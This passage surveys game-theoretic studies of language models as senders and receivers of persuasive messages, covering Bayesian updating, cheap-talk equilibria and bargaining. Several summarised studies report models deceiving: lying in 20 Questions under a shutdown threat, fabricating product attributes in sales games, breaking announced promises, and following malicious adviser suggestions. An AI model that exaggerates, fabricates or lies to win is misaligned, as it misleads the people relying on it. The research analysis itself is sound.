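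Asking a model for its beliefs can also change them. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and then revealed that one of them had performed surgery. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older chat models, gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. The test was easy because in nearly every run the models said that no nurses perform surgery, so the surgeon had to be the doctor. Even so, Claude's posterior depended on the order of the questions. It was 100 percent in all 210 runs where Claude had already estimated how many doctors and nurses operate, but its median was 95 percent when that question came last.

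Asking the questions in separate chats doesn't solve the problem. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related forecasts this way, the probabilities contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. When they asked within one chat, contradictions fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. A researcher who asks for the posterior in one chat and the hiring decision in another may therefore compare the decision with a belief that didn't influence it.

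### Over- and under-reaction

Economists have a compact way to describe systematic errors in updating. In Grether's model, named after the economist David Grether, one exponent, α, controls the weight of the prior and another, β, the weight of the evidence. In terms of odds, the probability of "excellent" divided by the probability of "weak", the rule is

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

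The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message in one state divided by its probability in the other. Under Bayes' rule, the exponents α and β both equal 1. The receiver under-reacts to evidence if β is below 1 and over-reacts if β is above 1. If α is below 1, the receiver gives the prior too little weight, which is called base-rate neglect.

In the grading game, the prior odds are 1/2 and the likelihood ratio after praise is 1/h. The employer hires if (1/2)^α × (1/h)^β is at least 1, so h must be at most 2^(−α/β).

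| Receiver | α | β | Belief after praise at h = 1/4 | Highest h it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Under-reacts to evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Over-reacts to evidence | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gives too little weight to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Only the ratio of the exponents affects the last column. The receiver in the bottom row has the wrong belief at almost every h but still takes the right action at every h. With a fixed prior, a researcher also can't tell from hiring decisions whether a model neglects base rates or over-reacts to evidence, and has to ask for its probabilities or vary the prior to find out.

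In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this rule and several others to imitate human judges. They took criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and split each into pieces of evidence. A program revealed the evidence over three rounds, and a model playing the court gave its belief and chose to convict or acquit. In half of the comparison, the program showed the evidence most favorable to the prosecution first, and in the other half it reversed the order. They tested six models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.

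Without instructions about updating, the models convicted more often when the evidence was stronger. Their beliefs correlated with an approximate Bayesian posterior, moderately for the larger models and more weakly for the smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues also report more convictions when the prosecution's best evidence came first, even if the prompt told the model to follow Bayes' rule. They compare this to the human habit of discounting evidence that contradicts an early conclusion. Only the verdicts after the last round can support that comparison, because until then the model has seen different evidence in each order. A perfect Bayesian could therefore have matched GPT-5's verdicts after the first round, when, with the Bayesian instruction, it convicted in 87 percent of cases in one order and 22 percent in the other.

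All six models convicted more often in the first round when told to over-react than when given the Bayesian instruction, whichever order the evidence came in. DeepSeek-V3.1's conviction rate rose from 56 to 88 percent with the prosecution's best evidence first and from 12 to 41 percent with its weakest first. The second increase fits the formula only if even the weakest evidence points slightly towards guilt. If that evidence favors the defendant, over-reacting should lower the conviction rate, and the model may instead have taken the instruction as encouragement to convict.

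For three small models, Cheng and colleagues compared beliefs before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded closeness to the prescribed posterior. The test used exponents and other parameters outside the training range:

| Model | Average error in belief, untrained | Average error in belief, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.175 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.266 | 0.170 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.280 | 0.232 |

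The average improvement is about a quarter, but the errors are still large. At h = 1/4, the employer's posterior is only 0.167 above the threshold, so an error of typical size for any of the trained models could reverse the decision. However, these figures may overstate the failure to update, because the target posteriors depend on ratings of each piece of evidence's strength that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied. A receiver could follow the rule correctly and miss the target because it read the testimony differently.

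### Senders with a known motive

Outside the laboratory, a receiver seldom sees the sender's signalling scheme. It may know only that the sender profits from a sale, and must decide how much to discount the message. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and what they earned from the recommendation. Each model rated how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the payment was, and how good the product was in light of the recommendation.

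Wu and colleagues judged the quality ratings against those of a rational listener, a model from cognitive science. This listener assumes that the speaker cares partly about its own payoff and partly about the listener's, and infers the likely quality from what such a speaker would recommend in each case. The researchers used each language model's own ratings of trust and payment to predict what its quality ratings should be. The correlation between predicted and actual quality ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large chat models. Among the reasoning models, it was about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was the listener itself, but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received the recommendation.

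Reasoning thus seems to have hurt performance in this test, although it helped in ProteinWorld. One difference is that ProteinWorld supplied every probability, while here the model had to decide how much to discount for a motive. The reasoning models in this test were also early, so the result may not hold for later ones.

Wu and colleagues then tested models on 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was never above 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to 0.31 at best. Some of the drop may not be a failure, because a sensible listener would also use the advert's description of the product, while the rational listener in this test considers only trust and payment. A high correlation also wouldn't show that a model discounts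 the messages enough, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the adjustment.

### Judging advice and following it

More recent models can apparently recognize bad advice and still follow it. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download among virus-infected websites, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, or picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser with access to the right answer. The researchers told the six models that the suggestions came from outside, but not what the adviser's goal was.

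Without advice, the models solved between 67 and 74 percent of the tasks. Helpful advice raised the success rate by 20 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by 41. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), the average rating was 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for malicious advice. They conclude that the models can evaluate advice but don't do so unless asked, because they trust the adviser too readily.

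If that is right, a model that would form the right belief when asked either doesn't form it or doesn't use it when it acts. The averages don't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that the models mainly followed the malicious suggestions they would have rated favorably. Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points, but almost none in the coding tasks, where the deception was presumably hardest to see.

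Robinson and colleagues also tested a method that forces belief updating and action into separate steps. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends, another has the model rate that action without the adviser's argument, and a third elicits the model's own choice without advice. A program updates a trust score for the adviser and follows the advice only if this score exceeds an estimate of the model's own ability. The method recovered 36 points under malicious advice but lost 17 points under helpful advice, nearly the whole benefit of having an adviser. The trust score starts at 0.5, and with the published settings a model whose ability is 0.7 would follow a first suggestion that differs from its own choice only if it rated that suggestion at about 0.9 or higher. Much of the recovery may therefore come from ignoring the adviser, which a receiver can do without judging the advice.

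### The best scheme for an unreliable receiver

All of these errors matter to the sender. Suppose an employer who is indifferent at h = 1/2 refuses with probability q. The professor's expected payoff is then (1 − q) × 2/3, compared with (1 + 2h)/3 for a lower h that the employer is sure to accept. The lower h is better whenever it is above 1/2 − q. Lin and colleagues ran each setting 12 times, so one refusal would correspond to q = 1/12. The textbook scheme, h = 1/2, would then have an expected payoff of 0.61, and the professor would do better with any h between 5/12 and 1/2 that the employer is sure to accept.

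If refusals occurred only at an exact tie, h = 0.499 would be enough to prevent them. A receiver that makes random mistakes doesn't become reliable as soon as the tie is broken, however. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) studies persuasion under quantal response, a standard model in which noise disturbs the payoff of each action and the receiver takes whichever then looks best. In the usual formula, an employer who gains g by hiring does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kg)), where a larger k means fewer mistakes. With k = 10, the professor faces these odds:

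| h | Employer's gain from hiring after praise | Chance that it hires | Professor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | over 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The best h is about 0.3, and the textbook's nearly perfect scheme yields no more than honesty does. With a more careful employer (k = 50), the best h rises to about 0.43 and yields 0.61. A sender who picks h = 0.3 may therefore be playing a best response.

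Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, model a receiver who takes an action within γ of the best expected payoff with probability at least 1 − δ and may otherwise do anything, so they don't assume any particular pattern of mistakes. A cautious sender plans for the worst such receiver and therefore needs a stricter kind of obedience, in which following the recommendation beats the alternative by more than γ. In the grading game, this means (1 − 2h)/(1 + 2h) > γ, so h has to stay below (1 − γ)/(2(1 + γ)). The professor can then guarantee almost 2(1 − δ)/(3(1 + γ)). With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, h is just under 0.41 and the guarantee is about 0.58.

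The same framework covers errors in belief, because Chen and Lin show that a receiver whose posterior is off by at most ε loses at most 2ε by acting on it. If the trained Llama model's error never exceeded its average of 0.175, γ would be 0.35, and a professor could safely choose h just under 0.24 for a payoff of 0.49. Some individual errors exceed the average, so even that scheme would sometimes fail.

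Their general result is that small γ and δ reduce the sender's payoff only slightly, provided that each of the receiver's actions is the only best one in some state. The grading game meets this condition. The condition fails in a game where the action the sender wants is never strictly better for the receiver, and the sender may then get nothing however much it reveals.

Approximate obedience also changes which benchmark a researcher can use. When the receiver best responds exactly, the sender can do as well with plain recommendations as with any other messages, so a linear program over obedient recommendations finds the optimum. Yang and Zhang prove that this does not hold when the receiver only approximately best responds. In their example with three states and two actions, plain recommendations give the sender at most half the payoff possible with a richer set of messages.

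A consistent bias is easier to handle than random mistakes if the sender knows the size of the bias. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, study a sender whose wording shifts the receiver's prior. They show that the sender's payoff can jump after a tiny shift if the scheme is fixed, but changes smoothly if the sender re-optimizes the scheme each time. An employer with a prior of 0.32 rejects h = 0.499, so the professor gets nothing. A professor who knows about the mistaken prior lowers h to 0.47 and still expects about 0.65.

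*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver who moves only a fraction *a* of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. Under its formula, the highest *h* the employer accepts in the grading game is (4*a* − 1)/(4*a* + 2). An employer who moves halfway accepts up to *h* = 1/4, and one who moves less than a quarter of the way won't hire even after fully honest praise. If the true fraction is 0.75, the professor's best choice is *h* = 0.4, which gives a payoff of 0.60. A professor who guesses 0.7 loses less than 0.02 of that payoff, while one who guesses 0.8 sets *h* too high and loses all of it.

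Pan and colleagues use this asymmetry to learn the fraction over many rounds. The sender starts with a scheme that any persuadable receiver would accept and exaggerates slightly more each time. After the first refusal, the sender goes back to the last accepted scheme and continues in much smaller steps. The total loss over T rounds grows only with log log T, compared with log T for binary search. But the method treats one refusal as proof that the sender went too far, and a language model may refuse a scheme in one round that it would accept in the next.

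## Messages without commitment: do models say too much?

Without commitment, the professor in the grading game can't write anything the employer should believe. Many advisers can be more credible because they share some interests with the person they advise. A sales assistant, for example, may want a customer to spend a little more than the customer would like, but not an unlimited amount. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can credibly say, and their answer is exact enough to use for scoring a language model.

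### A sender who wants a slightly higher number

In the standard version of their game, the state ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The sender sees the state and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a between 0 and 1. The receiver loses (a − ω)², so it wants the action to match the state. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so it wants the action to be higher than the state by b. The receiver's best response to a message is the average of all the states in which the sender would send it.

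Exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed every number, the sender would add b to the truth. Vague messages can be part of one, because the sender can exaggerate only by switching to a different message, which may raise the action more than the sender wants. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. The receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval.

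Take a state t on the boundary between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. The lower message leads to the action t − ℓ/2 and the higher message to t + ℓ′/2. A sender at the boundary has to be indifferent between these actions, because otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch messages. The sender's ideal action, t + b, must therefore be halfway between the two:

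t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1). This total must equal 1, so

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

A length has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if N(N − 1) is less than 1/(2b).

When b is 0.12, 1/(2b) is about 4.17. Two intervals are possible because 2 × 1 = 2 is below this limit, but three are not because 3 × 2 = 6 is above it. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the sender reveals only whether the state is in [0, 0.26] or [0.26, 1], and the receiver chooses 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of the receiver's choices.

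The lower interval is shorter because a sender who wants high actions is more believable when it reports a low state. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, and babbling is always one of them. Once b reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium.

### Eight models and 39,569 messages

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in this game. Four were chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The sender's bias b was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. For each bias, the researchers used the same 200 random states and three prompts. One prompt gave only the rules, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one called it an adviser and stressed accuracy and honesty. These prompts produced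 about 27,000 of the study's 39,569 messages, and the rest came from two follow-up tests.

The receiver was a statistical program. It estimated from some of a model's messages how the number in a message related to the true state, then used that estimate to choose actions for the remaining messages. If a model always added 0.12 to the true state, the receiver would therefore subtract 0.12.

To measure how much the messages revealed, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the states into 20 equal bins and calculated the normalized mutual information between the state's bin and the receiver's action. This measure is 0 if the messages carry no information about the bin and 1 if they identify it every time. In the most informative equilibrium it is 0.53 when b is 0.01 and falls to 0.18 when b is 0.12. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.96. (An earlier version of the study, with only the four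 chat models, gave a range of 0.78 to 0.94.)

The models revealed far more than any equilibrium allows, but they typically overstated the state by their bias, b. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.40, such a sender writes "0.52". Anyone who knows this habit can recover the state exactly, so the message is inaccurate but fully informative. A score for information is therefore the same whether the numbers are honest or too high by a constant amount.

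This also limits what the comparison of prompts can show. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found almost no difference between the payoff-maximizing prompt and the honesty prompt, but their main measures would also show almost none if a model switched from reporting ω to reporting ω + b. The information in the messages fell slightly as b rose, in the direction the theory predicts. Some of that fall may occur because a sender that adds b but never writes a number above 1 sends the same message for every state above 1 − b. Such a sender reveals a little less as b grows, without any strategic vagueness.

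The message "0.52" may not be a lie. The prompt gave the model a formula in which its ideal action is ω + b, then asked for a short message to the player who chooses the action. A bare number could be a false report of the state or a request for the action ω + b. The prompts also don't say that all states are equally likely or that the receiver knows b, and the equilibrium depends on both. A model that assumed the receiver didn't know b and would trust the message would have had good reason to send "0.52".

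### Telling the models how many intervals to use

A model might avoid the interval strategy because it can't work it out, or because it has no inclination to use it. In one follow-up test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals and how many there are, but not where the boundaries lie. They then counted how often the message named a correct equilibrium interval:

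| Model | Type | Messages naming a correct interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | reasoning | 84–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | reasoning | 65–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reasoning | 27–64% |
| Kimi-K3 | reasoning | 20–45% |
| The four chat models | chat | 0% |

The ranges cover the four positive values of b. The split between the two types of model has no exceptions, and the best answers were very close to the theory. With b = 0.04, GPT-5.5 switched messages at states of about 0.180 and 0.512, compared with theoretical boundaries of 0.18 and 0.51. It missed the lowest boundary, at 0.01, but only about two of the 200 test states were below it.

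A model could produce a correct interval by inserting b and the number of intervals into a memorized formula, since the solution for this version of the game is standard textbook material. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they asked the models for two more intervals than the game allows. With b = 0.12 they asked for four, for which the formula gives a lowest interval of length (1 − 2.88)/4 = −0.47. A model that carries out the calculation should detect that no such partition exists.

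Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, depending on b. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 often sent a bare label such as "Interval 9", which fits the stated number of intervals but gives no boundaries. Its good performance with the correct hint might therefore reflect either real calculation or a tendency to produce a partition for any number it receives.

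However, failing the control is only weak evidence that a model isn't calculating. A model can detect that an instruction makes no sense and still try to follow it, especially if it can send only one message and can't add an explanation. Reasoning models deliberated two to three times longer when the number was impossible, which suggests that they ran into the problem even though most of their messages didn't show it.

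The first analysis of the hint test got the result backwards because the statistical receiver was designed for single numbers, such as "0.0592", and misread messages that named an interval, such as "[0.26, 1]". It therefore sorted the models into the wrong groups. Hasani Balyani and colleagues discovered this when they checked the text of each message against the correct intervals without using a fitted program. They had already seen a similar failure with a receiver that relied only on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. These lose the value of a numeral, so messages that disclosed almost everything looked like babbling.

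They also found a fault in the program that counted intervals. Its penalty for each additional interval was so large that the count could never exceed two. A sender who disclosed every state exactly would therefore have scored two. That is the equilibrium number when b is 0.12, so the sender's play would have looked perfectly strategic.

### Was disclosure a mistake?

The models' messages were far from equilibrium, but they didn't cost the sender anything in this experiment. Whenever the receiver correctly computes the average state behind each message, its errors are as often too high as too low in the sense that they average out to zero. The sender's expected loss is then the receiver's expected loss plus b². Vagueness increases the receiver's loss, so it hurts both players equally:

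| b | Most intervals in equilibrium | Sender's loss, full disclosure | Sender's loss, equilibrium intervals | Sender's loss, babbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 0.0834 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 | 0.0849 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 | 0.0897 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 | 0.0977 |

At b = 0.12, the sender loses b² = 0.0144 by disclosing everything. With the two equilibrium intervals, the receiver's loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.035, and the sender's loss is 0.0144 higher, about 0.050. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because the models that followed it conveyed less information and gained nothing in return.

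In Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender who could commit to a scheme would choose full disclosure, because vagueness only adds noise to an action that the receiver will get right on average anyway. The professor in the grading game would instead commit to some exaggeration, since vague grades get jobs for students who would otherwise be refused.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that none of the models able to compute the equilibrium used it unprompted, but using it would not have raised the models' payoffs in that setting. In a separate test, they asked the models for both players' ideal actions. The reasoning models answered 41 of 45 questions correctly and the chat models 39 of 60, with Llama-3.3-70B making most of the errors. Misunderstanding the payoffs therefore doesn't explain why the reasoning models disclosed so much.

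But the claim that disclosure was the profitable choice depends on a receiver who learns the sender's habit, whatever that habit is. A receiver with a fixed rule creates different incentives. The sender's losses at b = 0.12, ignoring states so close to 0 or 1 that the action would leave the permitted range, are:

| Sender announces | Receiver takes the number literally | Receiver always subtracts b | Receiver learns the sender's habit |
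|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | 0.0144 |
| ω + b | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| ω + 2b | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 |

If the receiver takes the number literally, adding b gives the sender its ideal action and shifts the loss of 0.0144 to the receiver. The models' habit is then an exact best response, but it harms the person who relies on the advice. If the receiver always subtracts b, the best response is to add 2b. The last column is the only case where the size of the exaggeration makes no difference, because the receiver undoes it.

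The middle column explains why full disclosure isn't an equilibrium, even though both players would prefer it to the intervals. A receiver that subtracts b gives the sender a reason to add 2b, a receiver that subtracts 2b gives it a reason to add 3b, and so on until the numbers reach the upper limit and stop being informative. In a one-shot game, the receiver has no earlier rounds to learn from, so the sender has to guess which column applies.

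A reluctance to lie could stop this escalation. *Truth and Deception* (2026) shows in a related model that even a small penalty for lying can restore full communication. Suppose the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game also loses k times the squared distance between its number and the true state, and may write numbers above 1. Then, in one equilibrium, the sender adds b/k to the true state and the receiver subtracts it. At that point, the sender's loss from exaggerating slightly more would equal its gain from the higher action. If k is 1, the sender adds exactly b, as the models did.

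That match doesn't establish that the models are averse to lying, since a model that merely states its ideal action would produce the same number. Changing the prompt could help separate these explanations. If the model were told that the receiver would use the number without adjusting it, a sender with k = 1 would add only b/2, while a sender that states its ideal action would still add b. If the model were told that the receiver subtracts b, a purely selfish sender would add 2b and the other two would not.

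The receiver's behavior matters just as much for real advice. The models that Robinson and colleagues tested followed malicious suggestions even though they could recognize them as bad when asked, so they are more like the literal receiver than the one that learns. An adviser that adds b would do well against them.

### People say too much as well

Economists found over-communication in people long before anyone tested language models. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (working paper 2003, journal article 2006), Cai and Wang had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a version of the game for money. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The sender's ideal action was the state plus d, where d was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two students played each other more than once, so receivers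 could not learn a particular sender's habits.

Cai and Wang measured information by correlations. Each cell below gives the correlation in the most informative equilibrium, followed by the one they observed:

| d | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
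| 4 | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.00 → 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the conflict grew. But from d = 1.2 upwards, senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium. At d = 4, where only babbling is an equilibrium, receivers should have ignored the messages and always chosen 5. Because they trusted the messages, they earned about 6 points less per round than they would have with babbling, and senders earned about 7 more. Over 31 rounds at this level of conflict, Cai and Wang found no sign that the students were moving towards equilibrium.

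The averages combine senders who behaved very differently. Of the 32 students who played all 31 rounds at d = 4, two usually told the truth. Eight usually added 4 to the state, up to the limit of 9. This is the closest human equivalent of the models' habit. Ten sent 9 whatever the state was, and four came closest to a best response to the receivers they faced. The other eight fitted no type. Cai and Wang describe these types as levels of sophistication. A sender who adds d expects the receiver to believe the message, while one who always sends 9 expects the receiver to subtract d from it.

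Against the receivers the students actually faced, a sender who always told the truth would have earned about 23 points per round, one who always added the bias of 4 would have earned 46, and the best possible sender would have earned 50. Adding the bias was a good strategy against these people, but it would have earned no more than the truth against the receiver in *Truthful AI Advisors*, because that receiver learns any habit the sender has.

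Over-communication doesn't require a preference for honesty either. Cai and Wang also fitted a quantal response model, in which players understand their opponents correctly but make random mistakes. It predicted a correlation of 0.33 between state and message at d = 4, compared with 0.38 in the data used to fit it.

Comparing the models with the students takes some care because the conflicts were of different sizes. The students' states covered a range of 8, so d = 4 is half of the range, while the largest bias for the models was only 12 percent of theirs. That corresponds to a d of about 1 in the students' game, where complete honesty is still an equilibrium because the next message up is 2 away, too far for a sender who wants the action only 1 higher. Hasani Balyani and colleagues never tested a bias of 0.25 or more, where talk should be worthless. Language models might keep adding b even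 then, whereas most of the students Cai and Wang could classify sent 9 almost regardless of the state.

The message format might also encourage exaggeration, since a sender who can only pick a number has few ways to be vague. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested this by letting people write freely. Over-communication and exaggeration persisted. Free text made the outcomes more efficient, and senders benefited more than receivers.

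### How often models lie when lying pays

In the simplest deception game, the sender knows which of two options is better for the receiver and gains if the receiver picks the other one. The sender's best response is to lie every time if the receiver always follows the advice, and to tell the truth if the receiver always does the opposite. We therefore can't judge how well a sender plays from its lying rate unless we know how the receiver responds.

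Messages can still be informative when the lying rate is high. If the two options are equally likely to be the better one, a receiver can choose correctly 80 percent of the time by trusting a sender who lies 20 percent of the time, or by doing the opposite of what a sender known to lie 80 percent of the time recommends. Only a sender who lies half the time conveys no information. Lying 80 percent of the time is the two-option version of adding b, since a receiver who knows the pattern can correct for it.

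Recent experiments with language models mostly leave out the receiver. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between an honest option that carried a stated loss and a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer immediately, they favored the honest option in about 80 percent of cases, though they tended to become less honest as the loss grew. Because nobody in the experiment received the message or responded to it, and the models themselves lost nothing by being honest, the result measures which conduct the models recommend, not a best response.

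Reasoning before answering made the models more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. But Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which deception became more common with larger models and more reasoning. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because a model reasoning about a moral dilemma is likely to recall arguments for honesty, while one reasoning about how to win a game may find that a lie helps.

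Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones. When Yuan and colleagues drew five reasoned answers per dilemma at temperature 1, a deceptive first answer was much more likely to change. Part of this difference arises because most answers were honest. If a model picked the honest option at random 80 percent of the time, a second draw would reverse 80 percent of its deceptive answers but only 20 percent of its honest ones. But Yuan and colleagues have other evidence for their view that deception is fragile. When they tracked a model's preferred answer sentence by sentence through its reasoning, the model stayed with deception for shorter stretches than with honesty, even in some cases where it finally chose to deceive.

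Results vary more in a game with a clear incentive to lie. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2026) had models choose an object in a game of 20 Questions and answer yes-or-no questions about it. They then split the conversation into parallel copies and asked about a different candidate object in each. A model that denied every candidate, including the one it had chosen, had contradicted itself to avoid losing. With a neutral prompt, the models kept to the rules. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B lied in 42 percent of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27 percent, while GPT-4o never did. It is less likely that the models had lost track of their object, because that should have happened with the neutral prompt too.

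Competition for sales produced much higher rates. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models played merchants who described their goods, and the researchers checked the descriptions against each item's true attributes. Under pressure to win, the merchants fabricated attributes in 82 to 99 percent of cases without an honesty instruction and in 43 to 93 percent with one. Instructions phrased as a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal or a checklist did not reduce fabrication much. A warning about the penalty to the merchant's reputation lowered the rate to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma stayed at 81 percent and Llama at 72 percent.

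We would expect this pattern from a sender who responds to payoffs, because a penalty reduces the gain from lying and a request for honesty does not. Yet even the two models that responded to the warning fabricated in almost half of the cases. Whether that was a mistake depends on the size of the penalty and on how many sales a false description gained.

A model can also say something false without planning to deceive anyone. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the prompt assigned each model a public announcement about its next move before the model chose what to do. Nine models broke these promises in 56.6 percent of cases on average. For most of them, the written reasoning gave no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise, as if it had worked out the highest-payoff action and ignored the announcement. Because the models didn't choose the announcements, these figures show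 only how little a promise constrained them and can't tell us how often they would make a false one. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, found that a single model could range from complete honesty to breaking almost every announcement, depending on the repeated game it was playing.

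## Bargaining over price with private information

Unlike a cheap-talk message, an offer binds the player who makes it if the other side accepts. An offer can therefore support a claim that words alone can't. For example, a shop owner who says that business is slow may be lying, but an owner whose shop is busy loses profit by ordering too little stock to back up the lie.

In Lin and colleagues' bargaining settings, both players knew the size of the prize. When only one player knows it, the other has to infer it from the offers, and the informed player may make misleading offers.

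### An order as a signal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. High demand averages about 80 units and low demand about 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The seller makes each unit for $30, the buyer resells it for $60, and unsold units are worthless. A contract fixes a quantity and a total payment. The most profitable order is 80 units when demand is high, with an expected surplus of $2,161 to divide, and 40 units when demand is low, with an expected surplus of $961.

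The players alternate offers for up to ten rounds. Both know the buyer's discount factor, δ_B, and the seller's, δ_S. If the seller also knew the demand, a buyer who proposed first would keep a share (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_Bδ_S) of the surplus. When both discount factors equal δ, this share is 1/(1 + δ), as in Rubinstein's game.

Suppose the seller takes an order for 40 units as proof of low demand. When both discount factors are 0.9, an honest high-demand buyer keeps 53 percent of its surplus, or $1,137. If it posed as a low-demand buyer, it would pay $1,655 for 40 units, sell them all for $2,400 and keep $745, so it does better to be honest. An impatient high-demand buyer, with δ_B = 0.4, keeps only 16 percent, or $338, if it is honest. If it posed as a low-demand buyer, it would pay $2,011 for the 40 units and keep $389, which is $51 more.

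In that case, the seller can no longer take an order for 40 units as evidence of low demand. A buyer whose demand really is low can convince the seller by ordering slightly less, 38.3 units for $1,959. A high-demand buyer who copied this contract would end up with $338, no more than it gets by being honest. The low-demand buyer loses less than $4 by ordering less, because it often couldn't have sold the last units anyway. The smaller order is credible because it hurts a high-demand buyer much more than a low-demand one.

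Game theorists call this kind of solution a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each player must make the best offer available, given how the other side will respond now and later. A player responding to an offer must choose the better of accepting and refusing, given their beliefs and what would follow a refusal. Those beliefs must come from applying Bayes' rule to the offers that each type of buyer makes in equilibrium. Here, the seller sees an order for 38.3 units, concludes that demand is low, and accepts a profit of $811 because refusing and making its own offer a round later would be worth no more.

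Bayes' rule is undefined for an offer that no type of buyer would make, such as an order for 50 units, because it would require dividing by zero. The theorist has to choose beliefs for these cases, and different choices can support different equilibria. Liang and Xu took the solution for games that the seller opens from a 2015 paper by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu. They derived their own solution for games that the buyer opens, and they show that it is an equilibrium but not that it is unique.

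### Good contracts, reached late

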